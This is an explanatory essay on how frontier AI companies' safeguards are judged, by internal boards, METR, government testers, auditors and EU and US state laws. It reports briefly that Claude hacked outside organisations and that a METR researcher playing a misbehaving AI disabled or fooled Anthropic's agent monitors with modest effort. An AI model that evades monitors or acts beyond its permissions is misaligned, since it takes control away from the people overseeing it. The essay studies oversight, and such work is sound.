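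- To *certify* is to declare formally that safeguards meet a fixed standard, so that customers, insurers or officials can rely on the declaration.
- To *block* is to stop the company from training, using or releasing a model.

Someone may be able to examine a company's safeguards, disclose their weaknesses or vote to stop a release without being able to do the other two. For example, a consultant may know every weakness in the company's filters but have no right to tell anyone, and a director can vote to stop a release without ever having seen the filters.

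| Who | Advise | Publish | Certify | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's leadership | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Yes | No | No | Yes, by delaying a release |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | No | No | When the case leans on competitors' risks |
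| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | – | No | No | Yes |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic | Yes | Yes, within limits that Anthropic sets | No | No |
| British and US government testers, working with companies voluntarily | Yes | Yes, in part | No | No |

Nobody in the table can certify, because the companies have not agreed on a standard to certify against.

### How the companies decide

At OpenAI, staff put the results of capability tests into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and what the evidence leaves out. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and the board's Safety and Security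 Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Outsiders join this process when OpenAI invites them. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion, and OpenAI promises to have outsiders test a model's abilities when OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and such tests are "available and feasible".

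Anthropic goes through these steps for each Risk Report:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weak methods and missing evidence.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next.
4. They send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

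The board and the trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from competitors' models. This check is valuable because Anthropic set up the trust with members who have no financial stake in the company. But it doesn't apply if the executives conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, and they don't need the trust's consent to reach that conclusion.

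OpenAI also allows itself to require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions do not include board approval.

Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework, staff write a safety case for a model that has reached a critical level. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. Version 2.0 listed three internal councils as examples of such bodies but did not specify which one would decide for a given model.

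Employees are a further check. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Its staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a non-disparagement agreement is not allowed to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Employees have access and knowledge that outsiders lack, but they can't block a decision, and many own shares in their company.

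thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy's "central principle is trust", because it asks for strong arguments and Anthropic can change it at any time. A change does need the board's approval, in consultation with the trust. Still, nobody outside the company's own structure has to agree.

### The problem with judging your own safeguards

The people who decide at each company whether safeguards are adequate are also responsible for its revenue and its position against competitors. This matters even if they are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the safeguards staff submit are adequate, and that executives approve all of these and half of the inadequate ones. A safeguard they approve then has about an 82% chance of being adequate. If an outside judge approves 90% of the adequate safeguards and 10% of the inadequate ones, that chance is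 about 95%. If a judge approves everything, the chance stays at 70%, so the approval provides no information.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists complaints about the company from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One is about a letter to Congress on the incidents in which Claude hacked outside organisations. Anthropic wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, which it later walked back. Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including its strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos. Both men can be right. A company may make real sacrifices for safety and still explain its own failures too kindly.

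Anthropic also had Claude, its own model, review the company's assessment of misalignment risk, and the August Risk Report includes that review. Claude can read the whole assessment quickly, but a favourable review from it is only as reliable as the assessment's first claim, which is that models like Claude are unlikely to be good at hiding things.

Companies reply that outsiders know too little to judge. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and a co-founder, pointed out in November that most of the research happens inside the companies, so outsiders struggle to see how fast it is going. METR's experience supports this. Its understanding of what might hold back Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it remained unsure of its final view.

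American aviation regulators accepted a similar argument when they let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX because those employees knew the aircraft best. After two crashes killed 346 people, a congressional investigation found that some of the employees meant to represent the regulator had not given it important information. Boeing's engineers did know more than the regulator, but that only justified relying on them for facts, not letting their employer influence the final judgment.

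The argument about access is also odd coming from the companies, since they control access. Expertise is a harder problem because few people outside the companies have worked with frontier models, and many of them used to work for a developer or hope to.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of the automated-research section in Anthropic's August Risk Report, which shows how much an outside reviewer can examine when given good access. METR read a private version of the report and much other internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's summary of that data, which included test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains them, spending on AI agents, code output, staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR's staff also met frequently with the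 two Anthropic researchers they considered best informed about the speed-up. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive to share.

In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It used this right in its longer assessment of the speed-up, which ran to about 100 pages before the redactions. METR said some cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. It told readers they had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal, according to ETV Bharat.

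METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have doubled its pace of progress by 15 July, which would cross the early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

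Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission, and catching it was probably the most useful result of METR's access. The finding also doesn't contradict the low risk rating, because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the danger is still small.

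METR published its review 113 days after the date the Risk Report covers, and by then Anthropic had trained three newer models. Even under Anthropic's formal procedure for outside review, which asks for comments within 30 days, executives can approve the report before reviewers comment. Reviewers can therefore influence the next decision much more than the one they are reviewing.

METR's shorter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had different terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto is a problem even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews the company allows.

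Neither review was about the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filtering of contractors' chats. If a company chooses which sections an outside reviewer reads, even an honest reviewer can miss the company's biggest problem.

The redactions might matter less if some people could read the full text in confidence. thezvi relays journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Elected officials could then check METR's reasoning without showing competitors how to speed up their research.

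### Did METR judge the safeguards?

METR's reviews of automated research have mostly been about capability. In May 2026, METR wrote that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the absence of any public report to the contrary indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the areas that mattered.

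A review like this catches sloppy reasoning, but the favourable verdict depended on the model being too weak to do the harm, so no safeguard had to work. Once a model is strong enough to do the harm, METR will have to judge whether the safeguards would stop a thief or a misaligned model, and it can't judge that by measuring research speed.

METR has also tested a safeguard directly. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, according to its June progress report (METR, 2026). The researcher needed only modest effort to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. But the software would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, because these models do much of their planning in text.

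The test found a weakness in the monitors that was tolerable for now because current models could not plan an attack without writing anything down. A later model might be able to, so an outside judge would have to repeat the test for new models rather than approve the monitors once.

The work was part of a wider trial. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies seem more willing to disclose whether their agents misbehave than what makes their research faster.

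So far METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall ratings, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and in its reviews of May and November 2026. thezvi sums up its October review as questioning the methods but affirming that the risk was low. The criticisms suggest that METR's agreement was sincere. But nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that the risk was too high, and the policy doesn't require the company to stop.

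### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators should work inside the leading AI companies with access like an employee's, and named METR as a suitable organisation. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. By 20 October Anthropic had published further details, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected METR's future work to have different terms from their own. The work for METR's November reports had begun well before the commitment, so the reports were not a product of the new arrangement.

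Embedded evaluators could solve the delay. An evaluator who attends the meeting where staff exempt contractors from a filter can object that day, whereas outsiders learned about the exemption more than a year after it began. But embedded evaluators might become too close to the people they are judging. Anthropic's rules for formal outside reviewers exclude anyone with a family, romantic or shared-household tie to someone at the company, but people who work side by side for a year can become friends without breaking those rules.

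Access alone doesn't give an evaluator any of the four powers. An embedded evaluator whose writing the company can cut is only a well-informed adviser. But if the evaluator can publish an overall judgment without permission, withholding only technical secrets, executives have to consider how the public will react before overruling that judgment.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and safeguards by agreement with the companies. When Britain founded its institute in 2023, the government wrote that the institute would not be a regulator or designate any system as safe, so its formal role is to advise and publish.

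Advice from government testers can still change what companies do. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after testers found a universal jailbreak, although nobody had the power to make it do so. A company can run a jailbreak and see that it works, which makes it much harder to dismiss than advice that a model's hidden aims might be dangerous.

Government testers have no shares in the company, and they can learn from intelligence agencies what real attackers are trying. But a government that wants its own companies to win also has a conflict of interest, and when access is voluntary, the testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they criticise. A government would need legal authority to block a model against its developer's wishes. Calvin complains that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would set an extremely high bar for the US government to do this.

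### The auditor in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". In November, ETV Bharat still described the administration's approach as encouraging companies to police themselves.

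The accord is unenforceable, so an auditor working under it can block a model only if the company agrees. The auditor could still be useful by publishing its findings or certifying that a company meets a standard. Whether anyone should believe the result depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor.

### Independence, liability and the missing pass mark

Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the state's regulator tried a different system on a random group of factories.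 A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them at random, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the result doesn't show which mattered most.

Random assignment would be difficult to copy for AI because it needs a large pool of auditors who can all do the job. A central fund is more practical. METR is funded by donations, but it needs the companies' cooperation to do its best work. Under Anthropic's rules, a reviewer's revenue, reputation and success should not depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with it. METR meets that standard, but so would an organisation that depended on AI companies for most of its reputation. The trust has to approve Anthropic's formal reviewers, which helps,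 but the company still selects them.

Liability is meant to keep auditors careful. Clients and investors, for example, can sue an accounting firm that approves false accounts. Liability works less well for catastrophes. Suppose an auditor with $1 billion in assets certifies safeguards that later fail, resulting in $100 billion in damage. The auditor can lose at most 1% of what the victims lose, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it only slightly more careful. If the law held auditors responsible for every attack, sensible auditors would refuse the work or fill their reports with disclaimers. A better rule might make them liable for negligence, such as failing to run tests they had promised, and require them to carry insurance up to a fixed amount.

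An auditor also needs a clear standard to judge against. Accountants can check a company's books against published accounting rules, but an auditor of AI safeguards would have to decide whether an argument was "strong" or a risk "sufficiently" small. Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company, and the company could hire the more lenient one.

An audit of procedures avoids this difficulty. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. It says the check will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This could confirm that the right people signed a Risk Report, but not that the report was sound. The French company PIP sold breast implants containing cheap industrial silicone for years while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV announced its inspections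 in advance, and PIP's staff hid the silicone before the inspectors arrived. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent.

Auditors could start with checks that don't require agreement on how much risk is acceptable. On unannounced visits, they could check that the biological-weapons filters run on every route into the model, that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval, and that the monitors cover every agent. The first check would have exposed the gap in Anthropic's contractor chats, but it would not have shown that the filters were good enough for everyone else.

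## What EU and US law requires

Legislators have so far mostly told companies to write their own standards, though they could set the fixed standard that auditors lack. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are in force. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' law takes effect the same day, but its audits begin only in 2028.

### One model under the EU Code

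The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced abilities. They must also give these models adequate cybersecurity. The Act contains little detail on how, so Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), a group of independent experts, wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

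Suppose a company has signed the Code and is developing a model with strong skills in biology. It divides the risk of biological weapons into *tiers*, which must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For every tier, the company describes in general terms the safeguards it would need. It also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. A signatory therefore can't leave the next level as undefined as Anthropic left ASL-4, although a few vague sentences might be enough to comply.

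The company also needs tiers for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, so it probably would not satisfy the Code by itself.

Next, the company chooses and justifies its *acceptance criteria*, the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Code lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable but requires a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the model improving after the tests, the tests understating its abilities, and attackers getting around the safeguards. In the invented example, safeguards had to stop 99% of the added successes to bring the first model down to the limit. With a threefold margin, they would have to stop about 99.7%. But the Code sets no minimum margin, so a company could choose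 10%, which would raise the figure only to 99.1%. It would then have to explain to the regulator why that margin was appropriate.

If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks. The Code gives eight examples, including filtering the training data, screening requests and answers, and opening access to vetted users first, but the company can choose others. The more the company's judgment of the risk depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it. This rule makes sense for biology, where a capable model may be safe only because of its filters.

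Protection against theft starts with a *security goal*, which names the attackers the company intends to stop. The goal must cover outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and their own hacking infrastructure. RAND describes its SL3 attackers in very similar words. The goal must also cover insiders, who under the Code include managers, senior researchers and AI models. Anthropic's May 2025 standard excluded employees who could get access to the weights, so it would probably not have met this requirement. A model weaker than one already available for download needs none of these security measures.

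The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. It normally has to do the full assessment only before it puts the model on the market, and can rely on lighter tests until then.

By the release date, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, what could make that reasoning fail, and how the risk compares with and without safeguards. Qualified outsiders must also have tested the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model or the company searched and found nobody suitable. The AI Office doesn't have to approve anything before release. If it thinks the company is acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the company has already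 sent its reasons for going ahead.

### What the Code measures protection against

The Code calls for measures "proportionate to the risks", so they should depend on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Capability still serves as a proxy for risk, because companies have to define their tiers by it. The Code applies proportionality mainly to the amount of scrutiny, especially the detail in documents and reports. It doesn't specify how much stronger a company's filters should become when the risk doubles. Small companies may also send shorter reports, although a company's size has little bearing on how dangerous its model is.

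Critics complain that companies define dangers better than safeguards, and the Code has the same imbalance. Tiers must be measurable, but safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for their purpose. The security rules are much more exact and include encryption of at least 256 bits and a check at least every six months on who can access the weights. A company can replace a listed security measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

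### What the Commission can enforce

Signing the Code is voluntary, as its chairs stress in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

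The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require safeguards, and tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

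The Commission can therefore block a model, unlike METR and the government testers. But an official who disagreed with a company's risk estimate would have to show that the company's criteria or evidence were inadequate. That would be hard because a word like "acceptable" is vague and much of the evidence would come from the company itself.

### California makes companies keep their promises

SB 53 places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. The term covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

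*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. They include the company's capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies after assessing a model, its protection of unreleased weights and its use of outside assessors. The law sets no minimum strength for any safeguard.

The framework also has to describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Because the company must comply with its framework, it has to carry out that review. But the law doesn't define adequacy or forbid the company from releasing a model if the review finds its safeguards inadequate. Releasing such a model would break this part of the law only if the company had promised in its framework not to release it.

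At or before release, the company publishes a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It also assesses the risks of using its models internally and sends summaries, which the public can't see, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months.

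A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. Since these duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%, while the EU's limit would allow a fine of $1.5 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations.

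A company can also loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance document counts as the legal framework, Anthropic might be able to break a promise that appears only in its policy without a penalty. The law does separately prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

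Despite these gaps, SB 53 made a difference. Before it took effect in January 2026, a company that ignored its published framework mainly risked its reputation.

The duty to report incidents has a high threshold. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, it counts only if the model caused catastrophic harm or deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not require a report.

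### New York's lost ban on unreasonable risk

New York came much closer to requiring adequate safeguards. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required companies to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. Deployment included a company's own use of the model, except for development and testing. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons or from a model committing serious crimes on its own. The penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation.

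Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the old article with one very similar to California's. The new article contains neither the ban nor the duty to have appropriate safeguards.

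*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the original act was signed on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original was due to take effect 90 days after signing, on 19 March, so the ban may technically have been in force for about a week.

Hochul's objection had some merit, because a developer could not know in advance which risks a court would call unreasonable. But courts routinely use the same idea in negligence cases. The legislature could also have addressed her objection by adding detail, such as which attackers a safeguard must stop and how often they may succeed, but it removed the requirement instead. In its findings, the new act still mentions care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", as SB 53 does, but neither law makes this a separate duty.

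Like California's law, the amended act requires a framework that covers reviews of whether safeguards are adequate, but it requires more detail. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and help pay its costs. The office can demand more information from them, but the act gives it no express power to set a minimum strength for safeguards.

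### Illinois adds an auditor

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) says the law, SB 315, borrows many of its core duties from California and New York. The law requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

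A summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists further rules on the auditor's access, how long companies must keep the records, and what they must publish about the results. Companies must also send the state's emergency agency summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

A compliance audit is only as demanding as the company's own framework, so audits could give companies another reason to avoid precise promises. Publishing the results might counteract this, since readers could see when a framework gave the auditor almost nothing to test. The company also hires its own auditor, which can compromise the auditor's independence.

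In 2025 California legislators proposed two other ways to use outsiders. Under SB 813, the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain a defence in lawsuits over injuries and damage. Outsiders would gain the power to certify models, which they currently lack, but a lenient certifier could protect a careless company from paying its victims. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct. Neither bill became law that year.

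The table compares the laws that did pass.

| Law | Who sets the standard | Adequate safeguards or disclosure? | When duties fall due | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for a company that follows the Code | The company sets tiers and acceptable risk; the Code sets the process and security objectives | Adequate safeguards: the company must find the risk acceptable before it proceeds | Throughout development, with a full assessment before release | AI Office and outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
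| California SB 53 | The company | Disclosure, and compliance with its own framework | Report at or before release; internal-use summaries usually every three months | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, original | The state, through the words "unreasonable risk" | Adequate safeguards | Before release or internal use | Attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million |
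| New York RAISE Act, amended | The company | Disclosure, and compliance with its own framework | As in California, from January 2027 | New state office; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | Disclosure, a framework it must carry out, and audits | Framework and audits from January 2028 | Independent auditor; attorney general and emergency agency | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |

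In every state that still has a law in this form, enforcement depends on officials. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois law. New York's amended act creates no private right to sue either.

### Federal proposals

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have effectively set a national standard because developers operate the same advanced models across the country. Congress could replace this standard with a federal law, or it could override state laws without replacing them. A budget bill included a proposal to do the latter, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

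Companies that want a single federal law argue that they would otherwise have to follow different rules in each state. So far the argument is weak for frontier safeguards, because the three laws are so similar. For example, a company can satisfy both California's and New York's deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting the shorter one. The argument would become stronger if states started to require safeguards that conflicted.

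In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. A company that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

In his November 2026 outline, Amodei suggests five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessments
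- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators with employee-like access
- speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely
- measures to pace frontier development more generally

He wants the law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants to keep existing liability, so a company that obeyed the law would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. SB 813's legal defence for certified companies would weaken that liability.

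thezvi agrees with Amodei on both points and would let Congress override state laws on frontier AI only in the narrowest areas. But he asks who would audit the risk assessments, who would decide what they must contain, and who would judge whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He has a similar worry about testing. The main developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences.

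He also thinks the companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. A law could require that access, but it would have to settle which secrets an evaluator may see and what the evaluator may publish.

Compliance with the proposed speed limits would be hard to measure. If a law restricted companies whose research had doubled in speed, a company could dispute almost any finding, because estimates like METR's vary so much with the method. Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors would be easier to enforce. A regulator could compare the date the model was ready with the date researchers first used it for that purpose, without estimating how much the research had sped up.
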